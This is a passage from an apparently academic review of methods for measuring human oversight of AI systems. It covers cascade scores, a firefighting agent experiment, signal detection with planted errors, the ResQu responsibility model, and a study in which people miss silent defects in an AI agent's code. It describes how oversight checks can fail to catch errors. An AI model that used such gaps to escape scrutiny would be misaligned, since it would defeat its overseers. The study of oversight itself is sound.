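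A common set of headings would partly avoid this drawback. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues expect that a basic set of properties, if abstract enough, could be useful in many fields, although the metrics would have to differ. Calvert makes a similar claim for a framework intended to fit any domain. Gaube and colleagues provide some evidence. They turned their framework into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. In the hiring case, this revealed that two people shared the oversight in a way that might leave neither feeling responsible. The same headings worked in all four fields, but the people who applied the template had also developed it, and it produced descriptions of oversight, not measurements.

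If every evaluation used the same headings, such as understanding, time, authority and responsibility, an evaluator could compare which aspects two studies cover, even if their scores remain incomparable. Under each heading, an evaluation would state how it measured that aspect in its field or that it did not measure it. Following Crootof's idea of a floor, the headings could be a minimum that no provider may drop and that each field can add to. The triage study would then have had to report that it measured neither participants' understanding of the agent nor their authority to overrule it.

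## Combining several measures into one score

An evaluation that covers understanding, time, authority and responsibility produces at least four scores, but a hospital choosing between two team designs would find it easier to compare a single score for each. Researchers on automated driving have proposed using the lowest of the scores as the overall result, because control is only as strong as its weakest condition.

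### The cascade approach

A driver may have a hand on the steering wheel and still be unable to prevent a crash. *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control* (Calvert, Johnsen and George, 2024) cites takeover times of 2 to 26 seconds for people in automated cars. If a driver needs 20 seconds and has five, understanding the car perfectly and feeling fully responsible for it doesn't help. Lack of knowledge can matter just as much. In the Boeing Max crash of 2018, the pilots did not know that the aircraft had a new automatic control system, so their training and authority were of little use against it.

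The *cascade approach* turns this idea into a scoring rule. It goes back to *A human centric framework for the analysis of automated driving systems* (Calvert, Heikoop and colleagues, 2019), and Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022), in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, explain how it works. An evaluator rates each person involved, such as the driver or a designer, from 0 to 5 on four aspects:

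- how far they exert operational control
- how far they are involved
- how well they can understand and use the system
- how well they understand their moral responsibility for it.

For each aspect, the evaluator keeps the highest rating that anyone received. The final score is the lowest of these four. For a car that can drive itself or let a human drive, the ratings were 5 and 4 for control and involvement but only 2 each for understanding and responsibility, so the result was

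min(5, 4, 2, 2) = 2 out of 5.

Keeping the highest rating for each aspect can hide a weakness when several people share the oversight. Suppose the developer of the haemorrhage tool gets 5 for understanding and 1 for responsibility, while the radiologist gets 1 and 5. The cascade keeps both fives, but the tracing condition it is supposed to measure requires understanding and responsibility in the same person. Taking each person's lowest rating first, and then the highest of those, would give 1.

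The theory also only partly supports using the minimum as the combined score. If understanding is a necessary condition, a team with no understanding has no meaningful control, however well it does on the other measures. But a team with moderate understanding may still gain some control from having more time.

### The firefighting experiment

Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025), in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, applied the rule to 72 people who supervised an AI agent in a simulated fire. The participants came from the researchers' university and personal contacts, and most were between 25 and 34. They had 15 minutes to rescue the victims in a burning building with 14 offices. The agent searched the rooms and put out fires, and four kinds of decision came up along the way:

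- whether to go on searching or switch to containing the fire
- whether to extinguish a fire or evacuate the victims first
- whether to send in firefighters to find the source of the fire
- whether to send them in to rescue a critically injured victim.

The agent estimated how morally sensitive each decision was, on a scale from 0 to 6, and then kept the decision or gave it to the human. Its formulas came from a survey in which 54 people rated similar situations. For a rescue far from the source of the fire, at a temperature above the safety threshold, the formula is

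sensitivity = 6.47 − 0.05 × minutes until the building may collapse.

With 40 minutes left, the sensitivity is 4.47. The less autonomous agent gave the human every decision above 3.5, so it would hand this one over, while the more autonomous agent would decide by itself because its threshold was 5.0. The researchers treated 4.2 as the appropriate threshold because that was where survey respondents became uncomfortable with an agent deciding. Participants could take any decision away from the agent or pass it back.

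Everyone worked with both agents. One left 71% of the decisions to humans, and the other left 19%. The researchers varied the order of the agents and of the two buildings, so any differences between the agents are unlikely to be due to one building being easier.

Each participant received one of three kinds of explanation. All three included the situation, the options and the estimated sensitivity. One group saw nothing more, while another also saw how much each feature, such as the number of victims, contributed to the estimate. The third also saw the possible good and bad consequences of both options.

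The combined score had five parts, because Verhagen and colleagues split the ability to understand and use the system in two. They rescaled each part to run from 0 to 1 and used the lowest as the combined score.

| Part | How the researchers collected it | How often it was the lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Reported control | seven statements after each task, rated 1 to 5, including ones about overview and time pressure | 19% |
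| Situation awareness | share of correct answers to multiple-choice questions about the fire, during two pauses | 19% |
| Understanding of the agent | share of correct answers to questions about the agent, during the same pauses | 39% |
| Correctness of interventions | share of correct behaviour in the log, judged by the thresholds | 10% |
| Sense of responsibility | two questions after each task, rated 1 to 7: how responsible the participant and the agent were for bad outcomes | 12% |

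Some of these parts are questionable. Of the 11 questions the paper lists about the agent, six ask which victim it found in which office, so a participant could understand how the agent allocated decisions and still score badly. The responsibility score averages two answers, one about the participant and one about the agent, and the paper doesn't mention reversing the second. If the researchers didn't reverse it, blaming the agent raised the score.

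### What the combined score detected

The average combined score was 50.6% with the less autonomous agent and 46.9% with the more autonomous one. The difference is significant but small, considering that one agent gave people nearly four times as many decisions as the other.

Verhagen and colleagues also recorded an *agreement rate*, the share of the agent's allocations that participants left unchanged. The next table compares effect sizes from a rank-based test, which are not on the same scale as the d values of the triage experiment. An asterisk marks a significant effect.

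| Measure | Effect of autonomy | Effect of explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Combined score | 0.26* | 0.21 |
| Agreement rate | 0.63* | 0.34* |
| Reported agreement | 0.33* | 0.08 |
| Trust in the agent's morality | 0.36* | 0.19 |
| Trust in the agent's ability | 0.11 | 0.19 |

Of the four measures that detected the change in autonomy, the combined score showed the smallest effect. It also took by far the most work, requiring two surveys after each task and 16 questions during it. The agreement rate came from the log and required no extra data collection. It was the only measure that detected an effect of the type of explanation. People who saw possible consequences changed more allocations than the other two groups, mainly by assigning decisions to themselves.

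The combined score might still be able to detect the effect of explanations. Its effect size of 0.21 is not much smaller than the 0.34 that was significant for agreement, and this comparison was between separate groups of people, which makes any effect harder to detect. But the way the score works gives some reason to expect a weak result. Correctness of interventions was the lowest part in only 4% of cases when people saw consequences, compared with 10% and 16% in the other groups. Reported control was the lowest in 24%, compared with about 17% and 16%. Verhagen and colleagues suggest that taking over more decisions was more demanding. One part may therefore have improved while another got worse, and a single score can hide both changes.

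The same thing happened with autonomy. Reported control was the lowest part in 26% of cases with the less autonomous agent and 12% with the more autonomous one, while correctness of interventions was the lowest in 1% and 19%, respectively. People had more work to do with the less autonomous agent and more mistakes to correct with the other. A designer would want to know this, but a difference of four percentage points doesn't show it.

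When the researchers asked directly, only 38 of the 72 participants had noticed the difference between the agents. Of those 38, 22 preferred the less autonomous agent, 11 preferred the other and five had no preference. Verhagen (2026), in the dissertation *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, summarises the findings as suggesting that people prefer more involvement to greater agent autonomy. The stated preferences are weak support for this, because a split of 22 to 11 or a more uneven one would occur by chance about 8% of the time. The ratings of agreement and moral trust are better evidence because they come from all participants.

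### When people agree without checking

The large effect on the agreement rate partly reflects how many decisions each agent kept. Suppose a participant takes back one in ten of the decisions kept by either agent and never gives the agent any of their own. The less autonomous agent keeps 29% of the decisions, so the participant changes 2.9% of all allocations and the agreement rate is 97%. The more autonomous agent keeps 81%, so the participant changes 8.1% and the rate is 92%. The participant treats both agents the same way, but the rate is lower for the more autonomous agent because it has more decisions to take back.

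It is also unclear whether high agreement is a good sign. Verhagen and colleagues treat the agreement rate as an objective measure of meaningful human control because it shows whether people intervened or passively complied. Agreement was lower with the more autonomous agent, over which people had less control according to the combined score. But it was also lower when people saw possible consequences, and the researchers conclude that these participants took on more responsibility. Lower agreement can therefore accompany either less control or more active supervision.

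Suppose an agent keeps 40 decisions, eight of which it should have given to the human. One supervisor checks all 40 and takes back exactly those eight, for an agreement rate of 80%. Another takes back eight harmless decisions and also gets 80%. A third never looks at the screen and gets 100%. Only the first supervisor exercised the control that the design was meant to provide.

The three supervisors differ in their *hit rate*, the share of wrongly kept decisions that the human takes back. It is 100% for the first supervisor and zero for the other two. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024), in *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, discussed this measure with five experts on meaningful human control. Two of the experts argued that missed interventions matter much more than unnecessary ones. A supervisor who takes over everything would have a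 perfect hit rate and make the agent pointless, but would at least be in control.

In the experiment, participants took back on average 27% of the decisions with a sensitivity of 4.2 or higher that the more autonomous agent had kept for itself. This is in effect a low hit rate, but it depends on the 4.2 threshold, and Verhagen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can say objectively when an agent should hand over a decision.

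The less autonomous agent kept no decisions in that range, so participants had no necessary interventions to miss. The scoring rule for that agent penalised only unnecessary interventions, so someone who never intervened got full marks for correctness. This rule may explain part of the less autonomous agent's advantage in the combined score, because a passive participant could lose points only with the other agent.

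Planting errors would make the comparison fairer. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives credit for human oversight only if it has been tested with planted errors at a realistic workload. Researchers could have planted the same errors for both firefighting agents by having each keep the same few decisions that clearly belonged to the human. But a precise test needs many planted errors. By the calculation that *R-BED* applies to rule violations by AI agents, a supervisor who catches all 60 planted errors might still miss up to 6% of errors in the long run. A 15-minute task is too short for 60 planted errors, so researchers would have to pool results from many participants.

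### An improvement that leaves the minimum unchanged

Suppose a fire brigade tests three versions of an agent. The first is the one it uses now. The second also sounds an alert whenever it makes a sensitive decision itself. The third sounds the same alerts but no longer explains itself, which makes the screen less cluttered.

| Part | Current agent | With alerts | With alerts, without explanations |
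|---|---|---|---|
| Reported control | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Situation awareness | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Understanding of the agent | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Correctness of interventions | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Sense of responsibility | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| **Minimum** | **0.40** | **0.40** | **0.25** |
| **Average** | **0.55** | **0.63** | **0.69** |

The alerts raise the share of correct behaviour from 50% to 90%, but the minimum score stays at 0.40 because understanding of the agent is still the lowest-scoring part. A brigade that looked only at the minimum would conclude that the alerts were useless.

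The average reflects the improvement, but it also ranks the third version highest, even though that version's users score no better on understanding the agent than someone guessing among four answers. High scores on the other measures make up for this loss, and the minimum is designed to prevent that. Giving understanding more weight could reverse the ranking, but then the result would depend on a weight that somebody has to choose.

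If the brigade reports all five parts separately, it can see that the version with alerts is at least as good as the current agent on every part and much better on one, so it is the better of the two under any weights. The third version is better than the second on three parts but worse on understanding. The separate scores show this trade-off, but the brigade still has to decide how much weight to give understanding.

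The experts in the 2024 focus group preferred profiles too. One said that combining the scores into one removes information, and the others agreed. Verhagen and colleagues illustrate this with an overloaded operator whose successive cascade scores are 3, 3, 0 and 0, and an inexperienced one whose scores are 3, 3, 2 and 2. The overloaded operator has the lower result but may be easier to help, if the only problem is that they cannot interact with the robot in time. Checking this requires the original ratings, because each cascade score is the lowest rating up to that point, and the overloaded operator's last zero may therefore hide a perfect rating for responsibility.

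In the 2025 experiment, the researchers partly followed this advice. They reported how often each part had the lowest score, but not its average score under each agent, so readers can't tell by how much understanding or reported control changed.

Testing each measure in a profile separately makes real differences harder to detect, because a Bonferroni correction for five tests lowers the significance threshold for each test from 5% to 1%.

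But the minimum has a statistical problem of its own, because it picks out whichever part had the worst luck. Suppose all five true scores are 0.60 and chance gives each measurement a standard deviation of 0.15. The lowest of the five will then average about 0.43. This amount of noise is realistic for the firefighting experiment, where situation awareness and understanding each rested on eight questions per task. With a 60% chance of answering each one correctly, luck alone gives the score a standard deviation of

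√(0.6 × 0.4 / 8) = 0.17.

Asking more questions would reduce the noise and so raise the average minimum, even if people had no more control than before. Studies with questionnaires of different lengths would therefore not be comparable. Verhagen and colleagues interpret scores of 47% and 51% as moderate control with room for improvement, but measurement error may account for part of the shortfall. An average doesn't have this bias, because errors in opposite directions tend to cancel out.

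### Comparing scores from different scales

Both the minimum and the average require scores on a common scale. The usual way to rescale a score is

(score − lowest possible score) / (highest possible score − lowest possible score).

Rescaling each measure to run from 0 to 1 gives them all the same range, but it doesn't show that equal scores represent the same amount of control. A neutral 3 on a five-point scale, four correct answers out of eight, and correct behaviour in half of all decisions all become 0.5. An operator who is neutral about statements on time pressure may be doing fine, but one who handles half the decisions wrongly is not.

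The minimum depends heavily on this assumption, because it has to identify which part is lowest. Suppose a participant has 0.40 for reported control and 0.50 for understanding, so the minimum is 0.40. The questions about the agent had four possible answers, so pure guessing gives 0.25 on average. If the researchers correct for this, the score for understanding becomes

(0.50 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.33.

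Now understanding is the lowest part and the minimum is 0.33. The participant's answers are the same, but the brigade would conclude that it should explain the agent better instead of reducing the workload. Easier questions would have the opposite effect. Understanding was the lowest part in 39% of cases, but this may therefore reflect how hard the questions were as much as how little people understood.

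Expressing each score as its distance from the group's average, in standard deviations, would remove differences in difficulty between measures, but it would also hide whether the scores were adequate. If nobody in the group understood the agent, they would all still be rated as average.

Another option is to define in advance what each score means. *The CASE Framework* (2026), intended for companies that run many AI agents, does this for layers of organisational control. A layer scores 0.5 if at least half of the listed kinds of safeguard are in place on all critical agents, with documents to prove it and measured coverage. Two assessors can then check each other's scores. But half the safeguards in one layer may not protect as well as half the safeguards in another.

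Evaluators could make the parts of a human-AI team's score comparable by expressing each one as the share of the agent's errors that the human could stop if that part were the only weakness. Suppose an operator recognises 50% of the errors and has enough time to stop 80% of all errors. The minimum of the two scores is 50%. But if recognition and time are independent, the operator stops only 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of the errors, because there isn't enough time to stop some of the errors they recognise. Giving the operator enough time for every error would raise this to 50%, although the minimum would not change. Even on a common scale, the minimum is therefore only an upper limit on control, and the operator may have considerably less.

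## Validity: whether the measures track actual control

Control scores, whether combined or reported separately, are of little use if they measure something other than control. Suppose a hospital compares two versions of its haemorrhage tool and finds that 80% of diagnoses follow the clinical protocol with the old version and 95% with the new one. Software calculates the figure from the records, so it costs almost nothing, and a difference of 15 points is easy to detect over thousands of scans. But the radiologists sign whatever either version produces without looking at the scan. The higher score reflects a better tool, but the radiologists have no control with either version.

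The new version also has a slider for setting how cautious the tool should be. Because of a programming error, the slider does nothing. The radiologists don't notice, since the tool usually does what they would have wanted. In a questionnaire, they report more control than before.

The hospital can extend its coverage by adding a quiz on the manual to measure understanding and a record of how long each scan is on screen to measure time. But a radiologist may know the manual and still not recognise a wrong result, and a scan may be on screen while the radiologist is on the phone.

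Van den Bosch and colleagues accept that a team may follow guidelines by coincidence, but argue that systematic and sustained compliance generally demonstrates control, especially if the person's explanations support this. Sustained compliance makes luck unlikely, but the agent could still be complying on its own, as the tool does in the example. To rule that out, someone has to change what the human wants or what the agent does and see whether the outcome changes accordingly.

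Van den Bosch and colleagues' results on felt control also give some reason for doubt. Participants' ratings suggested that they had a good overview and not too much time pressure. But they also rated the task as difficult, and some told the experiment leader they worried about whether they had done the right thing. The researchers concede that someone could agree that care was well distributed while feeling little control over the agent that distributed it.

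### What older fields ask of a measure

A measure is valid if it reflects the thing it is named after, and reliable if it gives the same result when that thing has not changed. The three criteria include neither validity nor reliability, though researchers in other fields have long asked for both.

OMERACT, an international group that works on outcome measures for rheumatology, adopted a "filter" of three criteria for such measures in 1998. *Truth* means that a measure captures what it is supposed to capture, without bias. *Discrimination* means that it distinguishes the situations of interest, which requires both reliability and sensitivity to change. *Feasibility* means that people can apply it easily, given limits on time and money.

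In 1986, O'Donnell and Eggemeier proposed that a measure of mental workload should be sensitive, intrude little on the task, require only modest equipment and training, and be acceptable to operators. They also asked for *diagnosticity*, the ability to show which kind of mental resource is under strain.

| Demand | OMERACT filter | Workload criteria | Van den Bosch and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
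| Easy to collect | feasibility | intrusion, implementation requirements, acceptance | feasibility |
| Shows differences | discrimination | sensitivity | sensitivity |
| Shows where the problem lies | no separate criterion | diagnosticity | partly, through complementary measures |
| Includes all relevant aspects | truth | no separate criterion | coverage |
| Gives the same result when nothing has changed | discrimination | no separate criterion | none |
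| Reflects the thing it is named after | truth | no separate criterion | none |

The three criteria thus resemble the OMERACT filter, but they omit most of its truth criterion and half of its discrimination criterion. The workload criteria have the same gaps, so the omission is not unusual. In research on human-AI teams, Asiala and McCarthy (2024), in *Individual Differences and Team Qualities to Measure in a Human-AI Teaming Testbed*, were stricter. They screened questionnaires for availability, reliability and validity, and suitability for the task and participants. They accepted two personality tests that earlier research had validated, one with 20 items and one with 120, though they worried that the second might be too long. The triage questionnaire has not been validated, so whoever uses it has to supply evidence that it is valid.

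Reliability matters partly because it limits validity. The correlation between a score and the true quantity behind it equals the square root of the score's reliability. For compliance over one round of 16 triage decisions, the rough estimate of reliability was 0.39, so the correlation is

√0.39 = 0.62.

One round of measuring compliance would be a mediocre guide to who has more control, even if compliance and control were the same thing. But even a reliable measure can be worthless if it doesn't track control. For example, a record of whether a doctor signed a report can be accurate without showing whether the doctor had any control over what the report concluded.

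### Whether the three criteria already imply validity

A defender of the three criteria could reply that they include validity when read strictly. A set of measures covers the relevant aspects of control only if the measures capture those aspects. A measure must also be sensitive to differences *in control*, and the share of diagnoses that follow the protocol would fail this test in the hospital example.

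The reply is right about the wording but doesn't help an evaluator much. Coverage corresponds to what psychologists call content validity, which people usually judge by comparing a list of aspects with a list of measures. By that method, the triage study would count as covering the influence of the operator's values, because it has a score called moral control. Only a closer look at the score revealed that an agent could obey those values perfectly and still score about zero.

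Sensitivity raises a similar difficulty. Van den Bosch and colleagues infer it from differences between team designs that they expected to differ in control. This is a recognised way to collect evidence of validity. If theory predicts that one group has more of something than another, a valid measure should show it. But the prediction has to be specific, and they predicted only that the designs would produce "dissimilar outcomes", not which design would give people the most control. Almost any significant pattern would have confirmed that prediction. The designs also differed in who made the decisions and how well, which can change compliance without changing the human's power over the team.

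Validity therefore needs a test of its own, using evidence about control that doesn't come from the measure itself.

### Planting errors

One such test is to plant errors, as the firefighting study could have done. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) analyses how people detect errors using signal detection theory, which separately measures how well people can tell errors from correct outputs and how readily they report an error. The first is usually called "sensitivity", but this report calls it *detection ability* to avoid confusion with the sensitivity criterion.

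The calculation needs the hit rate, the share of errors that the person corrects, and the false-alarm rate, the share of correct outputs that the person wrongly changes. It converts both into positions on a normal curve, written z, where z(50%) = 0, z(80%) = 0.84 and z(5%) = −1.64. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies the theory to tests of how well people work with AI, gives the formulas:

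detection ability d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

threshold c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)].

A d′ of zero means the person cannot tell errors from correct outputs. A high c means they need strong evidence before they intervene. Suppose three radiologists each review 100 outputs of the haemorrhage tool, 20 of which are wrong.

| Radiologist | Errors corrected | Correct outputs changed | d′ | c | Right decisions |
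|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready to intervene | 16 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 1.68 | 0 | 80 |
| Reluctant to intervene | 10 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 1.64 | 0.82 | 86 |
| Guessing | 10 of 20 | 40 of 80 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

The reluctant radiologist has the same hit rate as the one who guesses, and nearly the same detection ability as the one who readily intervenes. A hospital that counted only right decisions would prefer the reluctant radiologist, who misses half the errors. Sending this radiologist on a course about recognising bleeds would also be the wrong remedy. The guesser needs training or better information, while the reluctant radiologist may need more time, or a superior who doesn't resent being asked to check a scan.

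Gaube and colleagues also distinguish monitoring from intervening. They treat monitoring as signal detection, and their conditions for intervening include authority, skill and willingness. Willingness, in their account, depends on how much risk people tolerate and how responsible they feel.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that evaluations based on accuracy and agreement with the AI can miss a shift in people's threshold, the amount of evidence they require. It compares AI that recommends an answer with AI organised around hypotheses, and reports that the second kind leaves people's thresholds close to what they are without AI.

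A high threshold isn't always a fault. The best threshold depends on how common errors are and what is at stake. In signal detection theory, a person should intervene when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from an error as from a correct output, where

β = (share of correct outputs / share of errors) × (stakes for a correct output / stakes for an error).

The stakes are the benefit of responding correctly plus the harm of responding incorrectly. Suppose they are four times as high when an output is wrong as when it is correct. If 20% of outputs are wrong, the best threshold is β = 4 × 1/4 = 1, which the radiologist who readily intervenes already has. If only 2% are wrong, the best threshold is β = 49 × 1/4, or about 12. With the same detection ability, the best policy is then to correct only about 26% of the errors and change 1% of the correct outputs.

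If an evaluator plants far more errors in a test than occur in normal work, people who notice this will intervene more readily, and a hit rate of 80% in the test may correspond to 26% in normal work. Their ability to detect errors is more likely to carry over, provided that they pay the same attention in both settings, so the evaluator should report d′ (detection ability) and c (the threshold for intervening) along with the hit rate.

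Small tests are also a problem because someone who catches all three planted errors has a hit rate of 100%, for which z is infinite. The usual correction, according to *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of planted errors, so the rate becomes 3.5/4, or 87.5%. This makes the calculation possible, but we still can't conclude much about anyone from three errors.

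### Errors without an agreed answer

Evaluators can plant an error only if there is agreement that it is one. Agreement is easy to reach on a missed bleed and much harder on an unfair decision. Langer and colleagues argue that signal detection also works for unfairness, but only after someone chooses a standard of fairness. For example, the triage agent's default preference for younger patients follows the Dutch guidelines but can violate a participant's convictions. An evaluator who planted such decisions would have to specify whether they were testing normative or moral control.

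The same difficulty affects Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) contrast checklists with empirical tests. An auditor with a checklist might confirm only that someone has told the overseer about automation bias. An empirical test would have overseers monitor a system for some time and record whether they notice wrong outputs and override them correctly.

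Checklists are easy to complete, but an organisation can complete every item without its overseers catching a single error. Empirical tests can show whether overseers catch errors, but they need expertise and their results may not apply to another workplace. It is also unclear how often an organisation would have to repeat them, for example after a software update or a change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, with a test where a checklist gives no clear result. That could miss the worst cases, because a checklist may give a clear result that is wrong. A small test with planted errors, even where the checklist looks perfect, would show whether its items are related to catching errors.

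Planted errors also test only part of control. A radiologist may recognise an error and press a button that has no effect, so the evaluator has to record whether the intervention changed the outcome. Planted errors are a poor test of instructions given before a task. In the slider example, the hospital could instead run the same scans at two settings and see whether the results differ.

### Calculating how much depends on the human

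Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer of Tel Aviv University base *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) on the premise that people have meaningful control only if they have some causal responsibility for the outcome. By this they mean an actual contribution to what happens, as opposed to a duty in a job description. Their approach does not involve counting errors.

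An older model calculates causal responsibility for a single event as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes that would have made the person's action decisive. If three doctors decide by majority vote and all approve a wrong diagnosis, one doctor's objection would have stopped it only if another doctor had also objected, so N = 1 and each doctor's responsibility is 1/2. Douer and Meyer consider this model unsuitable for designing systems, because a designer needs to know a person's average contribution over many uncertain future cases.

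Their own model uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. For a human who chooses between two actions with help from a system that gives one of two signals,

responsibility = H(X|Y) / H(X).

H(X) is the uncertainty about the human's action, X, before we know the system's signal, Y. H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains once we know Y. Entropy is the sum of −p × log₂ p over the possible actions, where p is the probability of each. The ratio H(X|Y)/H(X) is 0 if the signal determines the action and 1 if the two are independent.

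Suppose the haemorrhage tool flags half of all scans, and the radiologist agrees with it 90% of the time, whether or not it flags a bleed. The radiologist then reports a bleed in half of the scans, so H(X) = 1. Once we know the tool's output, the remaining uncertainty is

H(X|Y) = −0.9 × log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 = 0.47.

The radiologist's responsibility is 0.47/1, or 47%. If agreement rises to 99%, responsibility falls to 8%, and if the radiologist always agrees, it is zero. Disagreeing in one case out of ten is enough for 47%, so the percentage is not a share of decisions.

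Douer and Meyer applied the general model to autonomous weapons and found that human responsibility is often low even when people perform major functions. They conclude that policies of keeping humans in the loop are misleading. Their calculation assumes a stable system and environment with known statistical properties, so they advise caution where these assumptions don't hold.

### Calculated, observed and felt responsibility

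*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested whether people behave as the model predicts. Sixty students played quality inspectors in a factory, where each item was a rectangle on a screen. Defective items were longer on average than intact ones, but the lengths overlapped, so nobody could be certain whether an item was defective. A red or green square showed how a classification system had judged the item. Participants accepted or rejected it and immediately learned whether they were right.

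Half the participants saw rectangles that were hard to tell apart (d′ = 1), and the other half saw easier ones (d′ = 2.3). Every participant judged 100 items with a weak system (d′ = 1) and 100 with a strong one (d′ = 2.3). The first 50 with each system served mainly as practice. Forty per cent of the items were defective.

The researchers calculated the responsibility that an ideally rational person would have in each combination, then applied the same formula to what participants actually did. They also asked participants how much they had used the system, whether they had relied on it more than on themselves, and whether they could have done as well without it. The last column below gives the average of those answers, reversed where necessary so that a higher figure means more responsibility.

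| Human | System | Calculated | Observed | Felt (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The model predicted behaviour fairly well except when weak participants worked with a strong system. They should have followed the system almost every time but kept overruling it, apparently because they overestimated their own ability. Together, the participants and the system had a detection ability of 2.0, compared with 2.3 for the system alone. The participants had more influence than was optimal under the model, and this made the decisions worse, so a high share of human responsibility does not show that a team performs well.

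Felt responsibility followed the same order as observed responsibility across all four combinations. This is encouraging for questionnaires, but the conditions were favourable. Participants got feedback after every item, which radiologists rarely do, and the questions asked directly about reliance on the system, which the triage questionnaire does not. The ratings also depended more on participants' opinions of the system than on their own contribution. Observed responsibility accounted for about a third of the effect of the experimental conditions when it was the only intermediate factor in the analysis. When participants' opinions of the system and of their own ability were included, opinions of the system had the largest influence.

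### What the responsibility formula misses

The formula also has validity problems. A radiologist who overrules the tool in a random 10% of cases scores 47%, the same as one who overrules it in the 10% where it is wrong. Random overruling makes the outcome depend on the human but fails the tracking condition, which requires the outcome to depend on the human's reasons.

The formula can also underestimate people who make up their own minds. Take the strong participants and the strong system in the factory experiment, each of which classifies 87% of defective items and 87% of intact ones correctly. Suppose a participant never looks at the coloured square. The system then has no influence, yet the two still agree most of the time because both are usually right. If their errors are independent, the formula gives

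0.77 / 0.98 = 78%,

when the true human share is 100%. The better both become, the lower the figure gets.

A hospital could therefore raise its radiologists' responsibility by buying a worse tool, or even by using an equally capable one at a different setting. In a follow-up experiment, Douer and Meyer gave weak participants a strong system that flagged 99.6% of defective items and 65% of intact ones. The model predicts a human share of 73%, compared with 12% for the same system at its normal setting, because so many alarms are false that people have to judge for themselves.

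The formula can still be useful despite these objections. If the tool's output almost completely predicts what radiologists do, the radiologists either contribute little or are checking a tool that is nearly always right. Planting errors in the tool's output can help distinguish these explanations. A radiologist who catches most of the errors is probably checking, and one who approves them all probably isn't.

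### Comparing felt, behavioural and effective oversight

Douer and Meyer's participants could learn from their mistakes at once. People who supervise AI agents often never find out that they missed something. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied this situation with 36 people who used an AI agent to write short Python programs. They compared three kinds of evidence:

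- *perceived oversight*: how confident participants were that the program met all requirements, and how thoroughly they thought they had checked it, each on a scale from 1 to 5
- *behavioural oversight*: what they did to check it, such as reading the code, running it with their own examples or questioning the agent
- *effective oversight*: whether they found and fixed a planted defect.

Each participant had six tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct program, one with a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and one with a silent defect that the checks missed. The researchers varied the order between participants and told them that the checks covered only basic functions. After the first round, participants saw how their three programs had done.

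In a task about gym memberships, for example, the program had to add up charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's version ignored refunds. Running the supplied example might not reveal this error, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. The rate varied greatly between tasks, while confidence hardly changed.

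| Task | Silent defects fixed | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping class times | 8% | 4.08 |
| Building attendance lists | 25% | 4.08 |
| Finding the current status of machines | 33% | 4.00 |
| Ordering a waiting list | 45% | 4.27 |
| Merging duplicate tags | 50% | 3.83 |
| Calculating members' charges | 75% | 4.50 |

Confidence was highest for the task with the most fixes, but among the other five tasks it did not rise with the number of fixes. Of the 43 participants' programs that still contained a silent defect and had a confidence rating, 34 were rated 4 or 5. Average confidence on these tasks fell only from 4.17 to 4.09 after participants saw the first-round results.

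A hospital that asked its radiologists how confident they were would therefore learn little about which errors they miss. The study doesn't test the triage questionnaire directly, because confidence in a result is not quite the same as a feeling of control. Confidence is closer to the triage ratings of contentment with decisions, which have the same weakness because people can't be unhappy with an error they haven't noticed.

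The question about thoroughness worked better, but only for comparing a person with themselves. The sixteen participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking an average of 0.93 points higher on the task where they succeeded. Comparisons between people were uninformative, because someone who generally gave high ratings had not necessarily checked more than someone who gave low ones. This is a reason to prefer within-subjects designs, like the triage experiment, and to avoid a fixed pass mark for such ratings.

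### When activity looks like control

Behaviour was not a simple substitute for effectiveness either. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory automatic checks. A log that counted this would put oversight at 92%, more than twice the share of defects they fixed. The researchers traced where the other attempts failed:

| Stage | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did any additional checking | 65 |
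| Checked something relevant to the requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it this way | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted check. The most common failure was checking only things that weren't relevant. Many people reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work. In five cases, participants had the evidence but didn't realise what it meant.

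Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, while the share of cases with additional checking barely changed (92% and 91%). A count of checks would not have been sensitive to this improvement, because participants were choosing better checks and understanding the results, not checking more often.

Neither eye movements nor heart rate reliably distinguished participants who found a defect from those who didn't. Time was more useful. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. They also spent more of that time without typing when they fixed the defect (62% compared with 43%), presumably because they were reading or thinking. Counting inactivity as inattention would therefore have been misleading.

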